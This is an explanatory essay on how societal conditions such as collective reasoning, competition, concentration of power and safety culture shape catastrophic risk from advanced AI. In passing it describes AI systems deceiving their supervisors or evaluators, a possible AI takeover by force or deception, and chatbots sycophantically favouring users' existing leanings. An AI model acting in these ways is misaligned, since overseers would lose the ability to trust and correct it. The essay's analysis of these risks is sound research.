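# Societal conditions that influence the catastrophic risk posed by advanced AI development

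## What is meant by a societal condition that changes the risk from AI?

In the study of AI risk, a societal condition is a property of a society or its institutions that changes the probability or severity of an AI catastrophe without directly causing it. Examples include how well people reason together and how hard AI companies compete. Both may affect whether the AI development ecosystem (the companies, researchers, investors, regulators and publics whose choices together shape advanced AI) produces a catastrophe.

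The risk from an AI system depends on its circumstances as well as its capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system may excel at mathematics or software and still have little influence beyond the setting in which people use it. Much depends on what the system can access, with what permissions, for how long and under whose supervision. People and organisations mostly decide these things, and how well they decide them depends on the kind of organisations they are and the society around them.

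### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a global scale. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplied much of the vocabulary, describes it as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *What is existential security?* lists three forms this could take: extinction, irreversible collapse, or inescapable dystopia. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave examples of the two that leave survivors. People might live as foragers forever on a ruined planet, or under a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

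Other sources draw these lines differently, sometimes very differently, and *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a harm catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population. A US statute of December 2022, published by govinfo, covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation at the global scale. It limits existential risk to human extinction, so Ord's permanent tyranny would not qualify. California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Philosophers also disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential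 catastrophe*, asks whether it consists in a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, and whether to judge it before or after the fact.

This range of scales matters when judging whether a condition "reduces catastrophic risk", because something that prevents many incidents on the Californian scale might do nothing to prevent extinction.

The simplest way AI could cause a catastrophe is through misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that in 2022 researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. A catastrophe could also happen by accident. While training GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI mistakenly flipped the sign on the reward function, and the model learned to write fluent text that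 was as offensive as possible. Grey and Segerie report that the researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This could happen suddenly or gradually. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people deliberately release a highly autonomous system, and cases where AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence over time. It describes current capabilities as insufficient for a full loss of control, but it takes that judgement from the International Report, whose evidence stops before December 2025. The judgement may be out of date, since AI capabilities can change substantially in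 a year.

Finally, a small group could seize power by using AI for surveillance, propaganda and censorship until nobody can remove them. Everyone else would then have lost control, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

To see where a societal condition could enter these stories, it helps to take a risk apart. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow a formula from general risk analysis:

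Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and in the formula the word stands for how severe and how common that danger is. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage when they do. Their example is a car crash. Driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing safer roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability.

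The multiplication sign indicates only that the terms interact, so the formula is not meant for numerical calculation. For example, a seatbelt helps most when someone drives fast on bad roads.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the formula, which divides the whole product by the ability to cope. In the car crash, the ambulance and the hospital would provide this ability. For AI, it is a large part of societal resilience, the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to novel threats as examples. After a loss of control over a very capable system, the ability to cope might be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk is then "limitlessly great". It seems better to say that the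 formula breaks down in this case, since division by zero is undefined. Their practical point still holds, that if a society cannot recover from a disaster, all the useful work has to be done before it happens.

Technical safety research tends to reduce one component of risk at a time. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's scheme, making systems robust reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment (making an AI system's goals less hazardous) reduces the hazard. Work on the surrounding social system can reduce all three. For example, a company in a hurry may build a more dangerous model, release it to more people, and leave hospitals and power grids less time to prepare.

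Societal conditions also include how vulnerable different groups are to harm from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor on a five-point scale. The survey defines vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity to harm, so its terms do not match the formula exactly. The experts agreed that users of AI were extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, and they judged the firms that supply computing power and data least vulnerable. They typically rated AI developers 3 or 4, mostly because developers face lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators, not because they would suffer the direct harms. These ratings are opinions that nobody has checked against outcomes. If they are roughly right, the people with the most influence over the hazard bear a modest share of the damage, and no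 change to a model would alter that societal condition.

### Three levels at which risk arises

Hendrycks and Mazeika also sort risks by scope. AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely when it encounters unusual inputs or hostile users, or develops unexpected abilities. Operational risks concern the organisation that runs the system. Its staff may stop heeding alarms after too many false ones, thieves may steal the model, or managers may undervalue safety because a rival is close behind. Institutional and societal risks, such as an AI arms race, concern whether global society, or the institutions that decisively affect AI, can act in an informed and prudent way.

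Imagine that a model starts behaving oddly during a test. The monitoring software flags it, but the engineer on duty has seen forty false alarms that week and closes the ticket. The team is short-staffed because the company responded to a competitor's launch announcement by moving people to a product launch of its own. Better training of the model might have prevented the odd behaviour, but the false alarms, the staff shortage and the competitive pressure would still have been there when the next model was tested.

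### The list of 2022

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside wrote a series of essays on AI safety, much of it about technical research. The fifth, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, groups research problems under alignment, robustness, monitoring and transparency. An earlier essay argued that this kind of work is not enough, because some of the most important influences on AI risk are diffuse factors, which act through many indirect paths, so nobody can trace a single outcome to them. Hendrycks and Woodside named four such factors for society at large.

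They began with better collective epistemics, meaning that a group gets better at gathering evidence, forming accurate beliefs and correcting its errors. They reasoned that irrational people may ignore warning signs, dismiss correct claims and continue when they should stop. Their next condition was more attention to tail risks, which are unlikely but very harmful outcomes. People tend to ignore these, so few have much incentive to work on them.

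Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted wider moral circles. A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter, and it may include foreigners, animals or people not yet born. They granted that nobody needs a wide moral circle to want to stay alive, but said that having one can make reducing existential risk seem more important. Lastly, they wanted to keep malevolent people out of power, because an actively malevolent leader is harder to deal with than an apathetic one. Cautious, even-handed and altruistic leaders would probably lower the risk.

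The list comes with a remark that the factors may interact. For example, proactive attention to risk might not help much if malevolent people are in charge. It might arguably even do harm, since a ruler who understands catastrophic technologies well is better able to threaten others with them.

The list comes with little evidence, only a sentence or two of justification for each factor. The reasons are plausible enough to make the factors worth investigating, but they give no indication of how large any of the effects would be.

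For organisations, Hendrycks and Woodside had more to draw on. They compiled a longer list from research on accidents in dangerous industries, and it includes:

- competition from rivals with different safety standards, and pressure to deliver quickly;
- incentives inside the organisation, including retaliation against whistleblowers;
- the money, computing power and people that a safety team gets;
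- alarm fatigue, and cuts to inspection and maintenance;
- missing back-ups, fail-safes and overlapping layers of defence;
- laws, internal rules and pressure from the public;
- safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger.

They singled out safety culture, citing the engineer Nancy Leveson, who has advised on the design of hazardous technologies in several industries. Leveson calls it "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents", a line that Hendrycks and Mazeika also quote.

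### Accident research and public health

The organisational list draws on earlier research into accidents and safety. Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are to be expected in technologies that combine tight coupling with complicated interactions, however careful the operators. Todd La Porte, a political scientist, studied what sets apart organisations that run hazardous technology with remarkably few accidents. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system, including managers and regulators, rather than of any single component.

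All three moved away from looking for the "root cause" of an accident, which means working backwards along a chain of events to the part that broke or the person who erred. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that such a chain includes only linear causes. It leaves out feedback loops and background factors that made every link a little more likely to fail. They suggest asking how various factors contributed. For the same reason, they think it is a mistake to demand that every piece of safety work show a direct link to a particular failure. One difficulty with this broader view is that almost anything can count as a contributing factor to almost anything else. Hendrycks (2024) also warns in *Complex Systems* that interventions in complex systems often have unintended side effects.

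The idea of a risk factor comes from public health. Smoking does not guarantee cancer, and when a smoker gets cancer, no doctor can be certain that smoking caused it. Avoiding cigarettes is still clearly a good way to avoid cancer. Hendrycks and Woodside used this example along with similar ones, such as national wealth and child mortality. Fewer children die as a country grows richer, though one can seldom say which children the extra wealth saved.

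Ord applied the same idea to existential risk. *Existential risk factor* explains that, in this usage, a risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe and a security factor lowers it. The same terms apply to catastrophic risk in general. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Ord told Fitch that without it, perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century would disappear. Ord added that people tend to consider risks such as asteroids, pandemics and AI separately, and to treat work on broader problems of civilisation as a different kind of project. This makes it easy to miss a factor that affects several of these risks.

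The comparison with smoking is limited because doctors learned about the effects of smoking by comparing very large numbers of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can compare large numbers of civilisations that built advanced AI, and nobody could make further observations after an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this and relied instead on factors that have repeatedly proved useful in similar settings. This is reasonable, but it depends on how similar those settings are to AI development. Public health shows that a cause can be real and important without explaining any single case, but this does not establish that collective reasoning or moral concern is such a cause for AI risk.

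### Conditions, threats and policies

A threat, such as a terrorist group that uses an AI system to design a pathogen, does the damage directly. Intense competition between AI developers is a condition because it affects the risk indirectly. It may lead a company to release the system before anyone has tested whether it helps with pathogens. California's SB 53 is a policy that, under the text in AGORA, requires each large developer of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

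A policy can take effect without changing societal conditions. For example, every company could comply fully with SB 53 and still compete as hard as before. Conditions also influence policies. A legislature that cannot reason well about rare disasters is unlikely to pass a good law about them or to fund its enforcement.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a related distinction between a "state of vulnerability" and the single catalyst that is then enough to trigger a catastrophe. People might create that state themselves, for instance by giving an advanced system wide permissions in a high-stakes setting, or AI systems might bring it about. Societal conditions mostly act earlier, by affecting how likely people are to grant those permissions.

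The boundary between a condition and a risk is not always sharp. Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI race among their four sources of catastrophic risk, along with malicious use, organisational failures and rogue AI. Grey and Segerie put races in a separate class of "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely and more severe. Concentrated power can be both a cause of catastrophe and the catastrophe itself. The same is true of bad collective reasoning, which might lead to reckless use of AI and might also result from a flood of persuasive AI-generated falsehoods. In such cases, the factor counts as a condition when it makes some further harm more likely.

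Six conditions bear most closely on the people who decide how to build, use and govern AI: collective epistemics, the neglect of tail risks, the breadth of the moral circle, the concentration of power, competition and mistrust between developers, and safety culture inside AI companies. The first four follow the 2022 list, except that concentration of power, the degree to which a few people or organisations can decide outcomes that others cannot block, replaces malevolence in leaders. A malevolent leader is far less dangerous when others can stop them. Competition and safety culture come from accident research and are closest to the daily work of building AI. All six have some record in fields outside AI where failures have been common enough to study. Other candidates, such as climate change and mass unemployment, strain a society's capacity to handle any danger and are harder to tie to decisions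 about AI. Resilience matters a good deal for catastrophes that leave survivors able to rebuild, but much of its value comes after the harm has begun, which may be too late for the worst outcomes.

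## Why would societal conditions matter, and when would they not?

People who think societal conditions affect AI risk usually start from an argument about how complicated systems fail. That argument gives a reason to expect some effect but doesn't indicate its size. A separate argument, about how hard it is to make AI safe, helps identify when the effect would be large. If making AI safe were trivial or hopeless, societal conditions would make little difference to the risk.

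### The argument from complex systems

A complex system has many parts that affect one another, so studying the parts separately does not explain how the whole behaves. Financial markets, power grids and brains are common examples. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that the AI research community and the organisations that run AI systems are complex systems too. From there, their argument goes roughly like this:

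1. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, and a search for one root cause misses the diffuse ones.
2. The causes tend to multiply, so progress on one may be worth little while another is in a bad state.
3. People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe should therefore work on the diffuse causes too, including the state of society.

Step 1, the lesson of accident research, shows only that people could miss important causes. The argument depends mostly on step 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety technique has a 90% chance of working, the leading company has a 50% chance of adopting it, and there is a 50% chance that no rival releases a dangerous system first. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three go well is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 22.5%. Perfecting the technique would raise this to 25%. Raising the chance of adoption from 50% to 60% instead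 would raise it to 27%.

Hendrycks and Woodside went further, comparing work on only the most important factor to setting all the others to zero. This seems exaggerated, since journalists, universities and governments will go on influencing how well a society reasons even if everyone concerned with AI does nothing. They also recommended spreading effort over many factors, as an investor spreads money over many shares. One reader objected that investors do this to reduce the variance of their returns, and give up some expected profit in exchange. Someone trying to prevent extinction has no reason to care about variance and should put each hour of work wherever it reduces the risk most. That might still mean spreading the work around, if the first few people on a neglected problem achieve more than the thousandth person on a popular one. But this depends on the facts about each problem, and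 complexity alone is not enough to show that the work should be spread.

Another reader thought that Hendrycks and Woodside gave up too quickly on breaking systems into parts. Epidemiologists model an epidemic by writing equations for how people infect one another and calculating the results step by step. Their forecasts are useful even though the system is complex and the forecasts are only statistical. If the reader is right, anyone who claims that a societal condition matters still has to explain how it affects the risk. Hendrycks and Woodside partly agreed, and warned that work only distantly connected to catastrophe can easily end up serving unrelated goals.

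### Second tries, rivals and smarter machines

Engineers developed this way of thinking for hazardous systems that allow a second try. After an aircraft crashes, investigators study what contributed to the crash, and later aircraft are safer. A reader of the essay pointed out that an AI system that could disempower humanity might leave no one able to investigate.

This makes it much harder to learn which conditions matter. It does less to weaken the claim that they matter, because a company that ignores warnings is dangerous whether or not it gets another chance. Developers can also learn from smaller failures. However, Hendrycks and Woodside stressed that a large system does not behave like a small one scaled up. For example, deceiving its supervisors may become a good strategy for an AI system only once it is capable enough. A company could therefore learn all it can from minor incidents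 and still be unprepared for a major one.

The same reader asked who would enforce a safety culture while Google competes with Facebook and the United States competes with China. A company that spends more on safety has less to spend on capabilities, so a careless rival may overtake it, and its good intentions might then achieve nothing. This is a good objection to improving one company's attitudes in isolation, but not to the importance of societal conditions. Competition is itself a societal condition, and it matters a great deal if it can make good intentions ineffective.

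The lessons of safety engineering may not apply to machines that are more intelligent than their supervisors. Safety engineering relies on governments that can regulate companies and managers who can halt a dangerous project, and it has no record of controlling something that understands the situation better than the controller does. If its lessons do not apply, societal conditions would have to take effect earlier, while people were still deciding whether to build such a system and what to connect it to.

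### The argument from intermediate difficulty

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "problem profile", the technical facts that determine how hard it is to make AI safe, from the "competence profile", which is how well a civilisation can respond to the problem it faces. Competence includes the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely and to track and forecast the risk.

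A civilisation's competence makes the most difference if the problem of making advanced AI safe is neither very easy nor close to impossible. Even an incompetent civilisation will probably solve a very easy problem, and a competent one will probably fail at a nearly impossible one. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the research programme in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* covers scenarios that range from safety being easy to safety being extremely difficult.

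To illustrate the argument, suppose there are three ways the world might be and a society is either careless or careful.

| World | Probability | Risk in a careless society | Risk in a careful society | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Middling | 0.4 | 40% | 10% | 12 points |
| Hard | 0.3 | 95% | 90% | 1.5 points |
| All three | 1.0 | 45.1% | 31.6% | 13.5 points |

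The bottom row is the sum of the risk in each world multiplied by that world's probability. For the careless society, this is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 95 = 45.1%. For the careful society, it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 31.6%. The middling world accounts for 12 of the 13.5 percentage points between them.

A pessimist might give the middling world a probability of only 0.1 and the hard world 0.6. The total risk then rises to 61.6% in the careless society and 55.6% in the careful one, so being careful lowers the risk by 6 percentage points instead of 13.5. The pessimist thinks the danger is greater but sees less point in improving society. For an optimist who gives the easy world a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the difference is 3.5 points. People can therefore agree on how much a careful society would reduce the risk in each world and still disagree about whether it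 is worth working towards one.

The argument has two weak spots. The first is the table's assumption that a careful society in the hard world builds the dangerous system anyway. Such a society might instead notice how hard the problem is and stop, so its competence could help even if the problem were impossible to solve. If stopping reduced its risk there to 50%, the hard world would contribute 13.5 points, more than the middling one.

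In the easy world, developers can readily get AI systems to do what they want, but those systems could still serve a dictator or a terrorist. The argument from intermediate difficulty is therefore strongest for accidents and loss of control. For misuse and seizures of power, who controls the systems may matter even when the technical problem is trivial.

### How far gone is the situation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing did much to start the debate about superintelligent AI, thinks the world is deep in hard territory. Yudkowsky describes the situation with a logistic curve. If *x* is the logarithm of the odds of survival, the probability of survival is

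p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve is S-shaped, steepest at 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Doubling the odds raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%. Yudkowsky thinks humanity's chances are so low that doubling them would still leave them near zero.

The reason is partly technical and partly institutional. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who find signs that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. Management asks what to do, but nobody knows of a fix. The project continues because the evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind. Even if the two most cautious companies held back, a third would cause the disaster perhaps a year later.

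Yudkowsky still wants people to keep raising the odds of survival, and suggests thinking of each improvement as letting humanity "die with dignity". If something unexpectedly turned out to be easier than it looked, only people who had stayed clear-headed and prepared would be able to use the opportunity. But Yudkowsky denies that marginal gains in institutions this inadequate would noticeably change the probability of survival. A change large enough to make every developer stop would do so, but Yudkowsky does not expect one.

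Holden Karnofsky disagrees in *Success without dignity*, giving humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the relevant research fields stop growing and discover nothing surprising. Aligning AI of roughly human level may be easy. Developers could train some AI systems as watchdogs that argue as persuasively as they can that other systems are dangerous. Safe systems might then greatly outnumber unsafe ones, and people could use them for safety research, monitoring, or demonstrating the danger so clearly that governments act.

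Karnofsky expects all of this to look terrible up close, with companies gaming the standards and reckless people working even in the best laboratories. Karnofsky thinks most successful human projects look like that, including the eradication of smallpox. A bednet with large holes may still prevent malaria. So a society in poor condition can survive by luck, and improvements are worthwhile because they make it more likely that ordinary luck will be enough. Karnofsky lists some unglamorous improvements, such as communicating well and having a good reputation with regulators.

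Karnofsky acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement, and some of the optimism behind it is now out of date. When the essay appeared in 2023, the most capable models had received very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. Karnofsky found this reassuring because rewarding the outcome of a long task can teach a system to deceive whoever is judging it. Developers now rely on such training much more heavily, as Karnofsky guessed they would, so the technical problem looks harder than it did in 2023, though far from hopeless.

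It also shows that the difficulty of the problem depends partly on society's choices. How models respond to a given kind of training is a technical fact, but a company's choice of training depends on what its rivals are doing and how much time it thinks it has.

### When the decay of society is the disaster

In the discussion so far, societal conditions have only made a separate disaster more or less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) give them the same role in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, but argue that existing AI changes these conditions in ways that make familiar catastrophes more likely. For example, AI may increase rivalry between states, which may lead to a war between great powers that gives them reasons to use nuclear or biological weapons. An arms race could also divert attention from other dangers and encourage developers of more advanced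 AI to neglect safety.

In another of their causal chains, recommendation systems promote whatever keeps people looking at a screen, often content that makes them angry. The public becomes more divided and less well informed. Legislators become less willing to compromise, and during a pandemic many people reject masks and vaccines. The pandemic then kills more people than it would have in a less divided, better informed society. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how strong these effects are, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. Their work is therefore useful for identifying where AI might have an effect, but not for determining whether it makes nuclear war or pandemics worse overall.

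Other accounts don't require a separate disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe, with the "accumulative" hypothesis. In the latter, many smaller AI-related disruptions wear down society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. People who have learned to distrust everything they read cannot agree on how to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more errors under the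 strain. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Historians could object that plenty of civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh anticipates this and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 demonstrated when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But although the pandemic showed how fast trouble can spread, most of the world then recovered. Connections also let less damaged places help the others. The argument makes a terrible decade believable, but an existential catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that humanity would never recover.

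In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower path that requires neither a collapse nor a power-seeking AI system. They think economies and states serve human interests, to the extent that they do, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems have never been able to function without human work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers want to be paid, and can afford it because someone pays for the customer's own work.

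If AI can do nearly all of that work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that do not. Wages then fall, so households have less money to influence what the economy produces. People stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace, which speeds up the change. Governments come to depend on taxing AI profits instead of workers, so they have less reason to care what citizens want. The companies that benefit use their money to influence politics and culture, making the process harder to stop.

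In the milder version, people stay rich but no longer decide anything important. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. If they are right, the risk in the easy world in the table above is much higher than 2%, and most of it depends on societal conditions.

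The argument is doubtful where it assumes that a state which no longer needs people's work will stop caring about them. Many states look after pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners can vote, and they have children who work and would be angry if the state abandoned them. Nobody has seen how a government treats its people when almost all of them do little paid work, so history is a weak guide in either direction. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that voters can't be relied on to act in time, because each system people might use to protect the other systems is under the same pressure.

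It is possible to combine the two patterns. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, these harms together will be much worse than the sum of each alone, and the result could be an existential catastrophe. The second claim is the interesting one. It rests on four ways in which AI-related harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with anything else:

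- unemployment and inequality breed unrest, which weakens the state;
- constant emergencies use up money and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals;
- rich people can buy protection from the harms, so the people with the most power to act have the least reason to;
- disinformation stops people agreeing on what the problem is.

From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A small group might gain lasting control. People might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that nobody is in control any more. Or an AI system might take over by force or deception. A takeover that would fail in a healthy society might succeed in this one, because the system might already hold a good deal of power, and people would be slower to notice the attempt and worse at cooperating to stop it.

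Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate, and mostly sets aside interactions that would reduce the harm. A potentially important one is that a dramatic early accident might frighten governments into regulating AI properly, which would lower several other risks.

What a government should do depends partly on which of these accounts is correct. Kasirzadeh recommends central control to guard against a sudden disaster, with international monitoring of advanced AI development somewhat like the monitoring of nuclear materials. For problems that accumulate slowly, the better model is financial regulation, where many bodies each watch their own sector and share data about growing problems. A country could do one of these very well and have nothing in place for the other.

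### If institutions set the pace

All the gradual accounts assume that society has time to change, for better or worse. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that it does. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor defended an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

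Kapoor and colleagues complain that few people hold both beliefs. Many AI executives take the technology seriously but ignore the obstacles. Surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics do the same. They concentrate on slowing down capabilities because they assume that nothing later in the process could keep people safe. Defenders of existing institutions make the opposite mistake and treat every present arrangement as fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want people to ask how trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

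On this view, catastrophic risk from AI depends almost entirely on societal conditions. Institutions keep society stable as AI develops, but they need serious reform to keep doing so. Aligning AI models is one of many defences, and resilience is the most neglected of them.

How much societal conditions matter depends largely on whether AI can soon automate AI research, since rapid self-improvement could leave institutions with no time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and have begun testing it. They see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the most advanced AI agents produced. This is some evidence that institutions still have time, but it applies only to the agents tested, and the researchers intend to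 repeat the trials as models improve.

Benefits and harms also reach people differently. A new drug has to pass through trials, regulators and doctors before it helps patients, but a stolen model, or a system that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, can do harm without passing through similar checks. Slow institutions would therefore protect people better against gradual disempowerment, which happens only as fast as companies and governments adopt AI, than against a terrorist with a pathogen or a sudden loss of control.

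## Does better collective reasoning lower the risk?

Institutions can adapt to AI only if the people in them notice what is changing and roughly agree on what it means. Four groups do most of this reasoning, and each makes different decisions.

Company leaders decide how long to test a model, when to release it, and whether a strange result is a warning or a glitch. Researchers decide which dangers to study and what counts as good evidence of them, so the other groups depend on their judgement. Governments decide what the law requires, whether inspectors can check it, and whether to seek agreements with other countries. The public acts more slowly, through votes, purchases and complaints. A well-informed public might help a good deal with a danger that builds up over a decade, but it would be little help if a model started misbehaving inside a laboratory, where a few dozen people may have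 to judge the matter within days.

Hendrycks and Woodside feared that people would miss warnings and dismiss correct claims. People may also look at the same evidence and come no closer to agreement, in which case whoever wants to carry on usually does. AI research already has such disagreements. *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the survey because experts disagree about what follows from measurements of AI's ability to do AI research. Some expect an economic transformation if AI automates that work and others doubt it, and better measurements alone won't settle the disagreement.

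Good reasoning alone is also not enough. The managers in Yudkowsky's story might fully understand the danger and still continue because a rival is close behind, and an engineer who sees a problem may be afraid to report it.

### Why groups can be wiser than their members

The classic argument for trusting groups is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when several judges answer a yes-or-no question, each is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

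For example, take eleven judges who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which has probability

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. The sum is about 75%. With 101 judges it would be about 98%.

Now suppose that ten of the eleven copy the other one. The majority is then right only 60% of the time, because all eleven votes reflect one judge's opinion. The theorem also implies that when each judge is wrong more often than right, the majority does worse than a single judge. If eleven independent judges are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

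Discussion can spread good reasons as well as errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a single minute of discussion in small groups made their combined judgement more accurate. A group becomes unreliable when people adopt a conclusion without checking the reasons for it. AI researchers who went to the same universities, read the same papers and work for the same few companies may provide fewer independent opinions than there are researchers.

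### Do AI models make judgments more alike?

If millions of people consult the same few AI models, they might make the same mistakes, like judges who copy one another. Whether this happens depends on how similar the models' errors are and how closely people follow the models' answers.

The errors are very similar. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using the formula

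effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Independent judges with the same individual records would have reached a majority accuracy of about 94%. The real panel reached 72%, about the same as its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

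Models also share errors in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for nearly every question at least one model gave the right answer. Improving the models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

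People follow AI advice, at least partly. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants often changed their answers to match a consensus of AI advisers, though they more often kept their own view when predicting whether an offender would reoffend. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI help improved individual pieces of writing but reduced the variety of ideas across writers.

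*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the broadest experiment. It gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or updating a probability. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected people to move further apart.

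The convergence was mostly beneficial, because accuracy on tasks with a correct answer rose by 0.12 standard deviations. But advice that improves the average decision can still make rare errors more dangerous, because everyone makes them together. This would matter most if company leaders, regulators and journalists all asked the same few models whether those models were safe. As a precaution, people can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's, then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this kind of independent pooling makes the combined judgement more accurate.

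### Epistemic security and AI persuasion

AI could also damage collective reasoning if people use it to mislead others. In a 2020 report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues used the term "epistemic security" for, roughly, a society's ability to protect the processes by which people produce, share and assess reliable information. The threats include adversaries, who mislead on purpose, and "blunderers", who spread falsehoods in good faith. Limited attention and the difficulty of telling which sources deserve trust make both threats worse. A society might have all the knowledge it needs to handle a crisis and still fail to act on it.

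Several large experiments have since tested how well AI can change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

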